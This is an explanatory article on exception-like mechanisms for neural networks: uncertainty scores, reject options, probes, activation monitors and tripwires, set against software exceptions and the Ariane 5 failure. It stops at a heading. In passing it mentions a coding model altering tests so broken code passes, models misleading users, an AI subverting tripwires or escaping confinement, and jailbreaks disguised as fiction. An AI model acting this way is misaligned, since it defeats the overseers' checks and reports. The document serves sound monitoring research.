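# Exception mechanisms for neural networks: uncertainty, probes, circuit breakers and false alarms

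## What is an exception in software, and what would correspond to it in a neural network?

In programming, an exception is a signal that a program has met a condition it should not handle in the normal way. The signal interrupts normal execution and moves control to a handler, which is code a programmer wrote for that case. The UNIVAC I, a 1951 computer, did this in hardware when a sum was too large for it, and most programming languages now have exceptions built in.

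Neural networks have no exception mechanism. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers set during training, and it produces an output for any input, however strange the input or the network's internal state. Researchers have proposed several substitutes. Some estimate how uncertain the network's answer is, and some look for unusual inputs or unusual activity in the inner layers. Others train the network to interrupt harmful output or report its own failures. Software engineers have decades of experience with handling exceptions, including one disaster, and that experience is relevant to all of these proposals.

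### How a program handles an exception

Suppose a program divides a shop's daily takings by the number of customers, and one day nobody comes. The processor detects a division by zero and raises an exception. The instructions that would have used the result do not run, and control passes to the nearest handler, which might record "no customers" and let the program resume with the next day's figures. If no handler can deal with the exception, the program ends.

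*I2E*, an introduction to the programming language Eiffel, gives a strict form of the rule. Each routine (a named block of code that other code can call) has a contract, and an exception is a breach of contract. The handler may only return the routine's data to a consistent state and then either restart the routine or let it fail. Failure raises a new exception in the code that called the routine, where the handler has the same two options. In the worked example, a routine sends a message over a phone line that may drop. Each dropped line raises an exception, and the handler counts the failure and tries again. After 50 failures, the routine stops trying and records that the message did not go through.

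Exceptions in computer arithmetic usually don't stop the program. IEEE 754, the standard for calculations with fractional numbers, defines five exceptions, including division by zero and overflow (a result too large for the format). Kahan, the standard's principal architect, and Darcy explain in *How Java's Floating-Point Hurts Everyone Everywhere* (1998) that the default is to raise a flag the program can check later, substitute a value for the missing result, and continue. One divided by zero becomes infinity, and zero divided by zero becomes a special value, "not a number", which spreads through later calculations. Some systems also let the programmer request a trap, which makes the program jump to a handler instead.

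### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its first launch sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to one software exception and the response the rocket's designers had specified for it.

Two identical units measured the Ariane 5 rocket's orientation, one active and one on standby. Both ran software inherited from Ariane 4, including a routine that aligned the unit before launch. The routine kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, although it no longer served a purpose. It used a number that depended on horizontal speed, which grew larger than it had on Ariane 4 because Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster. The software converted this number from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. When the number exceeded that limit, the processor raised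 an exception. Engineers had earlier found seven variables open to this kind of error and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to limit the load on the processor, because they reasoned that those values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

The specification required a unit to respond to every exception by reporting the failure, storing the circumstances in memory, and shutting down its processor. The standby unit shut down first. The active unit shut down one data cycle later (at most 72 milliseconds) and sent out a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer treated as flight data. In response, the main computer swung the engine nozzles to their limits. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees into the airflow, the boosters separated, and the self-destruct system fired.

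The Board judged that the overflow alone would not have lost the rocket. It wrote that the shutdown "finally proved fatal", since the units could have kept supplying their best estimates of orientation. The designers had planned for random hardware faults, for which switching to a spare makes sense, but a spare running the same software has the same bug. The European Space Agency's *Ariane 501* (1996) lists corrections that include turning off the alignment routine after lift-off and no longer shutting down the processor when it detects a fault.

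Kahan blames the trap itself, writing that "a trap too often catches creatures it was not set to catch." In his account, which differs slightly from the Board's, the diagnostic data landed in memory that the guidance programs were using. He argues that under the IEEE default, the alignment routine would have raised a flag and produced an invalid number, the guidance programs would have ignored both, and the rocket would have flown on. This argument holds only if nothing important used the invalid number. That seems true here, since the Board found that the routine was useless by then, but it would not be true of every variable on board.

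Kahan and Darcy think that carrying on after an exception can be unsafe. An infinity can vanish from a calculation, because dividing any finite number by it gives zero. The final result may then look plausible but be quite wrong, with no trace of the infinity. They want flags for this reason.

### Why a neural network always answers

A neural network behaves much like arithmetic under Kahan's default policy with the flags taken away. Consider an image classifier, a network that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed list of objects. Its last layer produces a score z for each object, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one:

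pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

An image classifier that gives a picture scores of 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "lorry" converts them to 67%, 24% and 9%, and outputs "cat". Given television static, it also produces three percentages that add up to 100%, and outputs the label with the largest. It cannot output "none of these" unless a designer has added that option.

According to NVIDIA's documentation, its graphics processors, which run much of the world's machine learning, support no trap handlers for arithmetic exceptions and have no status flag for overflow. Adding these features would not solve the problem, because a network that labels an image of static "cat" has done every multiplication and addition correctly.

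Networks that answer in words can at least decline to answer, but how often they do so varies widely. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) gave five models that read both images and text an "unknown" option. With no image, all five chose it 0% of the time. With images heavily degraded by noise, two models chose it 78% and 81% of the time, and the other three between 0% and 3%. Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, blanked the images shown to nine models and counted refusals in 47.8% of 9,000 cases. The Qwen3-VL models refused 93% to 98% of the time, while Pixtral-12B answered in 72% of cases. Qwen3 models therefore almost never declined without an image in the first study, but nearly always did in the second. The set-ups differ, but the contrast suggests that declining is a habit learned in training that depends on the form of the question.

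A fabricated answer may also look like a real one. *Mirage Probes* (2026) uses the term "mirage behavior" for an answer that seems to be based on an image when the model has none. When an image is present, the output alone doesn't show whether the model used it, so the study compares each answer with the same model's answer to the same question without the image. This difficulty is one reason to look for detectors inside the network.

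### Condition, detector, threshold, handler

Any exception mechanism has four parts: a condition worth catching, a detector that responds to it, a threshold above which the detector raises the alarm, and a handler that takes over. On Ariane 5, the condition was a number too large for its format, the detector was the processor's check, and the threshold was 32,767. These three parts worked, but the handler's response led to the loss of the rocket.

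A neural network can register a problem without handling it. Hong and Quan found that in 28.1% of their cases, the blank image had registered inside the model and affected its output, but the model still made up an answer. A detector could have read that internal signal, but no handler was attached to it. In two of the families tested, larger models did this more often. In Qwen2.5-VL, the share rose from 25.5% in the 7-billion-parameter version to 40.1% in the 72-billion-parameter version. The newer Qwen3-VL generation almost never did it.

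It is harder to choose the condition that should raise an exception for a network than for a rocket, and the literature contains at least four options. The exception could be raised when the network's answer is probably wrong, when the input or the network's internal state is unfamiliar, when a user is asking for something harmful, or when the model itself is misbehaving, as when a program-writing model alters the tests so that its broken code passes. Research on image classifiers already separates the first two. *Into the Unknown* (2020), a paper on monitoring networks while they run, distinguishes detecting new kinds of input from predicting mistakes on familiar kinds, and distinguishes both from methods that look for a change in the data as a whole.

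These conditions can occur separately. A model can get a common question wrong and an unusual one right. A request for help with a nerve agent may be familiar from the training data, and the model's answer may be dangerous because it is accurate. An alarm for uncertainty would not be expected to fire in that case. Evidence that a detector works for one condition is therefore weak evidence that it works for the other three.

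### How to measure a detector

Many detectors proposed for neural networks read activations, the numbers a network computes in its inner layers while processing an input. For a photograph of a dog, one layer might produce 4,096 activations. A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to detect one property, such as whether a request concerns weapons.

A detector of this sort gives a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which it raises an alarm. With a threshold of 0.8, a request that scores 0.83 sets off the alarm and one that scores 0.79 does not. At a given threshold, the detection rate is the share of bad cases that set off the alarm, so a detector that flags 45 of 50 bad requests has a detection rate of 90%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that set it off, so 20 flags among 1,000 harmless requests is a false-alarm rate of 2%. Even a low false-alarm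 rate can cause many interruptions in a busy service, since 1% of a million harmless requests is 10,000.

Researchers often prefer a measure that does not depend on the threshold, such as AUROC, which is the chance that a detector scores a random bad request above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose three bad requests score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. The bad request scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. The detector needs a threshold below 0.4 to catch all three bad requests, which causes at least one false alarm. Avoiding false alarms requires a threshold of at least 0.8, and the detector then catches only one of the three bad requests.

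A detector with a high AUROC can still be useless at a low false-alarm rate. For example, a detector that scores 5% of harmless cases above every bad case, and the other 95% below every bad case, has an AUROC of 0.95. With the threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate, it detects no bad cases, because the highest scores all belong to harmless ones.

Results also depend on where the test cases came from. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a detector was built on and the data it is used on. For example, a detector built on short English questions might be used on long documents in Turkish. People cause some of this shift deliberately with jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get past a model's safeguards, such as a request for bomb-making instructions disguised as a scene from a novel.

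### Where the analogy breaks

Software exceptions depend on exact conditions. According to IBM's *Detecting and trapping floating-point exceptions*, the hardware always detects the five arithmetic exceptions, and the IEEE standard "rigorously defines" them. For example, the check for division by zero detects every zero divisor and is never triggered by a divisor of 0.001.

No such line exists for a wrong answer or a harmful request. A toxicology student and a poisoner may type the same question, and a detector that reads only the question must give both the same score, so any threshold either flags the student or misses the poisoner. Most cases are less extreme, but whenever the scores of bad and harmless cases overlap, lowering the threshold catches more bad cases and causes more false alarms, while raising it does the reverse. The designer has to choose how many misses to accept in exchange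 for fewer false alarms.

A neural network also lacks the kind of contract that Eiffel programmers write, which states what a routine requires and so helps define what counts as an exception. Nobody has specified which inputs a large network can handle, so the builder of a detector has to infer the boundary from examples.

Even in software, an exact detector can raise a false alarm. The processor on Ariane 5 correctly reported an overflow, but the overflow did not mean that the guidance system had failed. The Board describes the two units that shut down as still healthy.

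### Literal versions

Some engineers have applied the idea to neural networks and kept the software terms. *Neural watchdog*, a patent from the chip maker Qualcomm, describes a second neural network that monitors the first, for example by tracking the rate and pattern of its activity or its use of memory and processing. When the activity leaves its baseline range, the second network detects an "exception condition" and performs an "exception event". It may reset the first network, rewire it, or disable blocks of neurons, and it can save a record of the network's state before a reset. The European Patent Office's *Neural Watchdog* (2016) record dates the original US filing to 23 December 2013 and the US patent to 4 October 2016.

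The design is for spiking networks, whose artificial neurons communicate in pulses as biological ones do, and it targets instabilities and imbalances that could make the system fail. It is more like a fuse than a check on answers, because a network could give false answers while its activity stayed well inside the baseline.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used a related term, "tripwires", for tests that shut an AI project down if the system crosses some line. John Danaher's summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies lists three kinds. Behavioural tripwires detect attempts to break out of confinement, and ability tripwires detect capabilities that are new or growing too fast. Content tripwires monitor the system's internal processing for suspicious changes, such as in how it represents its goals, and are the closest precedent for detectors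 that read activations. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the same chapter, adds that the testing happens without the system's knowledge. Bostrom worried that an advanced AI might subvert the tripwires. He also worried that developers might lose patience with alarms that kept delaying their work, a problem that could arise with less advanced systems too.

The word "tripwire" has since taken on two meanings. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) uses it for levels of capability that should oblige a developer to act, close to Bostrom's ability tripwires. It can also mean a detector that triggers an automatic response while a model is running. Guardrails, a software library from OpenAI, is a clear example. According to OpenAI's *Tripwires*, the library runs its checks on every call to a model and raises a program exception named `GuardrailTripwireTriggered` when a check finds a violation.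 By default, this blocks execution. The developer catches the exception with the same `try` and `except` statements that would catch a division by zero in Python, and can read from it which check fired and at what stage.

Setting `suppress_tripwire=True` selects the other policy, in which the call goes through and the results record which tripwires fired. This record is a flag in Kahan's sense, so it offers protection only if the developer's program checks it.

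## Can a model's own uncertainty serve as the alarm?

The simplest exception mechanism for a classifier is an option to give no answer, which researchers now call the reject option. Machines that read printed characters in the 1950s made errors on worn or smudged type. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) asked which characters such a machine should reject to make the fewest errors at a given rejection rate.

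Chow's rule rejects an input when the probability of the best answer is below a threshold set by the relative costs of an error and a rejection. Suppose that misreading a digit on a cheque costs a bank £10, while having a clerk read it costs £1. If the machine's best guess is right with probability p, accepting it costs £10 × (1 − p) on average. That is more than £1 when p is below 0.9, so the machine should reject those digits. Chow later showed, in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), that an engineer can calculate the error rate from how the rejection rate changes with the threshold. Both results assume that the machine's probabilities are correct, but a neural network's often aren't.

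### Selective prediction

In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) brought the reject option to deep networks without assuming that the networks' probabilities are correct. Their system pairs an ordinary classifier with a rule that decides, for each input, whether to give the classifier's answer or output "don't know". Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. A system that answers 800 of 1,000 images and gets 16 wrong has a coverage of 80% and a selective risk of 2%.

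The user sets a target error rate. The method then sorts about 5,000 labelled images by the network's confidence and searches for the confidence threshold that lets the network answer the most images while keeping an upper bound on its error rate below the target. The bound allows for luck in the choice of labelled images, and in these experiments it had at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being too low. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the network got about 6.5% of images wrong when it answered all of them. With a 1% target, it answered 79% of the test images and got 0.9% of those wrong. With a 5% target, it answered 96%.

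Coverage falls on harder tasks. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the system could guarantee a 2% error rate only by declining about 40% of the images, even though an answer counted as right if the correct label was among the network's top five guesses.

This method needs a confidence score only to rank the images, because it estimates the error rate from the labelled examples. If the score ranks errors badly, the bound is still valid but may be well above the target. The guarantee holds only if new images come from the same source as the labelled ones.

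### Softmax confidence

Geifman and El-Yaniv got their best results using the largest softmax probability as the score. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) had proposed it as a baseline for later detectors to beat. The score separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.97 on handwritten digits, 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.87 on CIFAR-100.

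The same number was badly misleading as a probability. The digit classifier's confidence averaged 86% when its answers were wrong and 91% when Hendrycks and Gimpel fed it random noise.

The exponential in the softmax formula explains much of this. In the earlier example, doubling the scores of 2, 1 and 0 raises the share for "cat" from 67% to 87%, and tripling them raises it to 95%, although the image may look no more like a cat. An odd input that produces large scores is therefore labelled with high confidence.

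Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that ReLU networks, a common type, almost always become highly confident as an input moves far enough from the training data. Each unit passes on a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero, so the whole network is a patchwork of linear functions. An input that moves steadily away from the training data eventually stays within one patch, where the scores change in proportion to the distance. The gaps between the scores almost always keep growing, so the network's confidence in its top answer approaches 100%. Training the network to give low confidence on such inputs reduced the problem without raising the test error.

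Softmax confidence can still help detect nonsense, because real digits usually score even higher than noise. The AUROC for separating digits from that noise was 0.90. Inputs that differed less from the training data were harder to detect. Hendrycks and Gimpel took a network trained to label parts of speech in the *Wall Street Journal* and gave it tweets and blog posts. The AUROC was 0.80 for words from tweets but only 0.61 for words from blogs, which are closer in style to newspaper text. The network's average confidence on the blogs was 93%.

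### Semantic entropy

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to each possible next token. These probabilities reflect uncertainty about both the facts and the wording. A model with no uncertainty about the city might still divide its probability between "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris".

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measured the spread over meanings instead. Their method has three steps:

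1. Ask the model the same question several times, with random sampling switched on so that the answers can differ. The study used ten samples.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model judges.
3. Compute the entropy H = −Σ p log p, where p is the share of the answers in each group.

Suppose a model gives ten answers about when a bridge opened. Six mean 1932, three mean 1934 and one means 1928. With natural logarithms, which give entropy in units called nats:

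H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 ≈ 0.90 nats

If all ten answers mean 1932, they form one group with probability p = 1, so the entropy H is 0. Ten answers with different meanings give the maximum entropy, about 2.30. An alarm threshold of 0.5 would stop the ten different answers and let the matching ones through.

The standard version of the method weights each answer by the probability the model gave it. The counting version in the example performed about as well and needs only the text of the answers, so it works on models whose internals are private.

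Across 30 combinations of tasks and models, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79. Entropy over exact wordings and a classifier trained on the model's activations each reached 0.69. The classifier did even worse on questions from a different dataset than the one it was trained on. Semantic entropy needs no training examples, which is an advantage when the questions change.

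The grouping step can cause false alarms. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice. The method put these in separate groups and treated the model as uncertain, though the answers agree. The method also needs extra steps for long texts. For biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues split each text into individual claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and measured the entropy of new answers to those questions.

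The result also depends on how the samples are drawn. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes a multiple-choice question that a very small Qwen model got wrong. The entropy of the token it produced was zero, but five samples gave four different options. A model almost certain of one token would rarely produce the others, so the two measurements presumably used different sampling settings. One such setting is temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. *HACK* (2025) found more wrong answers with low semantic entropy at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1.

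### Consistent errors

If the bridge opened in 1934 but all ten answers give 1932, H is still zero. *Semantic Energy* (2025) describes five samples that are all wrong in the same way, which semantic entropy scores as reliable. Entropy compares an answer only with the model's other answers, so it cannot detect an error they all share.

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. The term excludes errors that a model has learned from its training data. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on those learned errors, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. Semantic entropy averaged 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones. Its AUROC was 0.58, against 0.77 to 0.92 for probes.

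Some confident errors may be detectable from the probabilities a model assigns as it settles on an answer. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examined this point in nine Qwen and Llama models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters. In 16% to 47% of the wrong answers, depending on the model, the correct answer had a probability of at least 0.2 at that point, which a detector could use as a warning. In the other wrong answers, the correct answer had little or no probability.

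Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, measured how consistent errors affect a system that must meet an error target. They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on one trivia question set and two medical or biomedical sets. They used three entropy scores and also trained a probe on the model's activations to predict whether its answer would be right.

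On the trivia questions, semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than the probe for Llama (0.88 against 0.81) and Ministral (0.82 against 0.75). The probe did better for Qwen (0.89 against 0.84), and the two tied for Gemma at 0.75. Many of Qwen's answers, both right and wrong, had an entropy of almost zero. The probe gave these answers a range of scores and often rated the wrong ones as riskier.

When many answers have an entropy score of zero, no threshold can separate the wrong ones from the right ones, which limits how far it can lower the error rate. Suppose 60 of 100 answers score zero and 12 of those are wrong. The strictest threshold that accepts any answers accepts all 60, so the error rate is 20%. Phillips and colleagues found that entropy scores could not bring Ministral's error rate on biomedical questions below 15% while still letting it answer a useful share of them. When they set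 a threshold to meet a stricter target on one set of questions, the error rate on new questions stayed well above that target.

Combining entropy with the probe lowered the floor and usually improved the other measures. The main exception was semantic entropy on the harder medical questions, where the combination did not reliably help meet error targets. The experiments covered only short answers and fairly small models, so the size of the problem in the largest models is unknown.

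### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a confidence score into a set of answers with a guaranteed chance of containing the right one. Suppose an engineer wants that chance to be 90% and has 99 labelled calibration examples. For each example, they record one minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer, so a high score means a bad prediction. The 90th smallest score becomes the cut-off. For a new question, the method returns every answer whose score is at or below the cut-off. If the new question comes from the same source as the calibration examples, the score of its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of falling in the first 90 places, which puts the right answer in the set. If the new questions are harder, more of their right answers will tend to score above the cut-off,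 and the guarantee fails.

A set with more than one answer can serve as the alarm. But the 90% is an average over all questions, so the method could be right 99% of the time on common questions and far less often on a rare kind. The guarantee also doesn't improve the underlying score. If a model often gives wrong answers high probability and right ones low probability, the cut-off has to be loose, which makes the sets large.

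Open-ended text has no fixed list of answers to choose from. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin, 2026) describes an earlier adaptation that calibrates when to sample another answer and when to reject one, and returns a set of sampled answers with a coverage guarantee. The paper proposes a rule that needs no calibrated threshold. Several variants of one model are fine-tuned, and the lowest and highest probabilities they assign to each answer are recorded. The system answers only if one answer's lowest probability exceeds the highest probability of every other answer.

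For example, if the variants give "Paris" a probability between 0.5 and 0.7 and "Lyon" between 0.2 and 0.4, the system answers "Paris". If one variant gives "Lyon" 0.55, it returns both. On multiple-choice questions, this rule gave a single answer 73% to 91% of the time, with an accuracy of 89% to 98%. Corrupting the text that came with the questions lowered the share of single answers from between 87% and 92% to between 65% and 71%. Because the variants share a base model and training data, they can also make the same errors.

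### The circuit that decides whether to answer

A language model can also decline to answer on its own, by writing something like "I don't know". Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of a model that control this. They tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on answerable and unanswerable questions from three datasets. The unanswerable ones included questions with no definite answer and questions about a passage that lacked the necessary fact.

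Before the model writes its first token, the researchers compare the score of the strongest token that would begin an answer with that of the strongest token that would begin a refusal, such as "Unsure". The difference correctly predicted whether the model would answer in 97.6% of cases. It also separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81. But it still indicated that the model would answer an average of 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for one Qwen model to 41% for one Gemma model.

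To find the responsible components, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each one and trained the gates to separate the two kinds of question. They then added a pressure that pushed every gate shut, and counted the components whose gates stayed open as promoting an answer. In a separate run, they pushed every gate open and counted the components whose gates stayed closed as promoting abstention. These components made up 2% to 12% of each model. The ones promoting an answer mostly acted in earlier layers, while those promoting abstention acted later and were often too weak to reverse the result. This may explain the pattern that Hong and Quan found with blank images, where a missing image registered inside the model but did not stop it from answering.

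Strengthening the abstention components by up to three times had much the same effect as moving a threshold. The models answered fewer unanswerable questions (20% instead of 30%) but declined more answerable ones (42% instead of 32%). Nguyen and colleagues got better results by training a small network on the activity of the circuit's components. The share of answerable questions that were declined fell from 32% to 13%, and the share of correct decisions rose by 12 points to 81%. The small network also made better decisions than the models did on two datasets it had not been trained on.

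Semantic entropy did little better than guessing on this task, with an average AUROC of about 0.53. One likely reason is that models trained to decline unanswerable questions do so with low entropy, as *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) found. Ten replies of "I don't know" have zero semantic entropy, as do ten correct statements of the same fact. Entropy therefore becomes less useful for telling whether a question has an answer as a model gets better at declining. The paper also found that entropy thresholds need recalibrating for each subject area.

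The circuit study is narrower than the word "hallucination" in its full title suggests. It covers questions that have no answer or lack the necessary information, but not wrong answers to answerable questions.

### Stopping in mid-reasoning

Many models now write pages of reasoning before they answer, so an alarm can go off partway through. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of Chow's rule at every token. A correct final answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and stopping is worth a value in between, such as the benefit of passing the problem to a person. If stopping is worth 0.3, the model should stop as soon as its chance of eventually being right falls below 30%.

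The researchers estimate this chance with a small network that reads the model's activations. They let the model finish many problems, mark each solution right or wrong, and train the network to predict that mark from every point in the solution. A wrong intermediate step therefore does not count as a failure if the model usually corrects it later. They prove that, with perfect estimates, stopping this way does at least as well as never stopping or deciding from the question alone. But it can do worse than a rule that waits until a fixed point to decide, because a solution that looks hopeless early may recover.

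The experiments used two models, with about 4 and 7 billion parameters, on school arithmetic and olympiad problems. The smaller model, Phi-3, got 16% of the olympiad problems right when it never gave up. When it gave up on 90% of them, it got 64% of the rest right, against 34% for the best alternative method. The larger model, Qwen2.5-Math, rose from 43% to 91%, against 75% for the best alternative. On average, the models stopped in the first half of the solution, which saved computation. A network trained on the arithmetic worked well on the olympiad problems without retraining.

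With the alarm set this strictly, Phi-3 finishes ten of every 100 olympiad problems and solves six or seven of them. Without the alarm, it would solve about 16, so the alarm prevents about ten correct solutions. This may be worthwhile if a stronger model or a person takes over the other 90 problems, but not otherwise.

### Results across tasks

Most of these detectors were first tested on short factual questions or mathematics. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, which also covered summaries, code and the use of software tools. It ran all the detectors on the same answers from four Llama and Qwen models, with five samples per question for the methods that need several.

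The AUROC results below are for one of those models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Perplexity measures how improbable the model's own tokens were on average, and can be calculated from a single answer. Stated confidence is the figure the model gives when asked how sure it is. The last column shows results for SAPLMA, a probe trained on answers labelled right or wrong.

| Task | Semantic entropy | Perplexity | Stated confidence | Trained probe |
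|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Answers from retrieved documents | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| Summaries | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Mathematics | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Science problems | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Computer code | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Use of software tools | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Multilingual questions | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.68 |

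Semantic entropy did much worse here than in the original study, scoring from 0.51 to 0.76 across all four models. Li and colleagues used half as many samples, and many of the answers were longer. Grouping whole summaries or worked solutions by meaning is harder than grouping dates. Perplexity beat semantic entropy in seven of the eight rows with a fraction of the computation, since it doesn't require generating repeated answers.

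The trained probe led in seven rows, but its training examples came from the same datasets as the test questions, which is the easiest condition for a probe. Access to the model's internals did not guarantee a good detector. On the smaller Llama model, detectors that read internal signals, those that used only the text, and those that used token probabilities all had an average AUROC of 0.66. On summaries, no detector did well with any of the four models, and the highest AUROC was 0.70.

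### Harmful requests

Of the four conditions that might raise an exception, likely error is the one uncertainty detects best, especially when the model's answers vary. Softmax confidence helps somewhat in detecting unfamiliar inputs. An uncertainty alarm can fire more often for harmless requests than for harmful ones.

Suppose someone asks ten times how to make a nerve agent, and the model gives the same correct method each time. Semantic entropy is zero, so the alarm does not go off. If the model gives ten conflicting and useless methods, the entropy is high and the alarm goes off. The alarm stops the less dangerous answers and lets the more dangerous ones through. Ten identical refusals also score zero, so entropy cannot distinguish a model that consistently refuses from one that consistently complies.

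Uncertainty can also miss misbehaviour by the model itself. Farquhar and colleagues exclude models whose training has led them to behave dangerously or systematically mislead the user, and argue that these cases need separate methods. For example, a program-writing model that alters the tests on every attempt would give consistent output, so its measured uncertainty could stay low.

Davidov and colleagues applied their stopping rule to prompts that tend to draw toxic replies. When the model gave up on 30% of the prompts, none of its remaining replies were toxic, while the best alternative method had to give up on 60% to achieve this. For this test, they redefined success as a non-toxic answer instead of a correct one. The score that triggered the alarm therefore estimated toxicity, and its definition did not include the model's uncertainty about its answer.

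## Can a monitor tell that a network is working in an unusual way?

Most uncertainty scores come from a network's outputs, but another group of detectors reads the inner layers. An engineer runs ordinary inputs through the network, records what those layers normally do, and sets an alarm for anything different. Unlike probes for known dangers, these detectors need no examples of the danger, which is useful for failures that haven't happened yet. But unusual inputs are often harmless, and the alarm responds to those too.

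### Patterns of active neurons

An early version came from research on self-driving cars. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes a monitor for ReLU networks that classify images. The monitor treats each unit in one layer as on (1) if its output is above zero and off (0) if its output is zero, so each image produces a string of ones and zeros.

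After training, the engineer runs the training images through the network again. For each class, the monitor stores the strings produced by the images that the network labels correctly. When the network later labels a new image, the monitor compares the image's string with the ones stored for that label. Small differences are common, so the monitor also accepts strings within a chosen Hamming distance (the number of positions at which two strings differ) of a stored string.

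Suppose a layer has five neurons and the stored strings for "stop sign" are 11010, 11000 and 01010. The network labels a new image "stop sign", and its string is 11011. This differs from 11010 in one position, so a monitor with an allowed distance of 1 accepts the label. The network also labels a second image "stop sign", but its string is 00101. This differs from every stored string in at least four positions, so the monitor raises a warning.

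The number of strings the monitor accepts depends heavily on the allowed distance. Of the 32 strings that five neurons can produce, it accepts three at a distance of 0, 13 at a distance of 1 and 25 at a distance of 2. At a distance of 3 it accepts 31, and only 00101 still sets off the alarm. A layer of 40 neurons can produce about a trillion strings, so the accepted share grows far more slowly with distance, but the engineer still has to choose how much distance to allow.

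Cheng and colleagues tested one monitor on a network that misread 1.19% of the handwritten digits it was given. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

| Allowed distance | Images flagged | Flagged images that were errors | Share of all errors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% | 16% |

At a distance of 2, the monitor gave warnings on only 0.6% of images. These warnings were informative, since the network was wrong on nearly a third of those images. But the monitor missed about five in six of the network's errors.

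A second network classified traffic signs, and its monitor covered only the stop-sign class and a quarter of the 84 neurons in one layer. At a distance of 0, the monitor flagged 32.92% of images, while the network misclassified about 3.27%. Raising the distance to 3 cut the flagged share to 4.58%, and the network had misclassified just over half of those images.

Cheng and colleagues point out that a warning is always genuine in the sense that no correctly classified training image produced a similar pattern. This condition is as exact as the overflow check on Ariane 5 and has the same weakness. At a distance of 0, about nine in ten warnings on the digits were for images the network had labelled correctly.

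### Boxes

An on-off pattern discards how active each neuron was. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) keeps this information by recording each neuron's lowest and highest values for each class. These ranges form a rectangle for two neurons and a higher-dimensional box for more. The monitor warns when an input's neuron values fall outside the box for its predicted class.

In their worked example, four training inputs of one class give the pairs (0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48). The box runs from 0.30 to 0.52 for the first neuron and from 0.45 to 0.51 for the second. When the network assigns a new input to this class, the monitor accepts the label if the input's values are (0.45, 0.50) and rejects it if they are (0.02, 0.33), even though the second pair is normal for the other class in the example.

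A single box around scattered points encloses a lot of empty space, where a strange input could go unnoticed. Henzinger and colleagues therefore sort each class's training points into clusters and draw a box around each cluster. Enlarging the boxes reduces false warnings, but more new inputs go undetected. In a test with five known digits and five new ones, boxes about 9% larger gave no false warnings.

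The boxes were also faster. Checking 10,000 digit images took 2 seconds with boxes on four layers and 17 seconds with the on-off monitor on one layer. The on-off monitor ran out of memory on a layer of 84 neurons. But boxes need plenty of training data. The traffic-sign set had fewer than 1,000 images per class, too few for the boxes to cover the normal range, so Henzinger and colleagues used coarser clusters and enlarged the boxes by 10%.

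### Distance from normal

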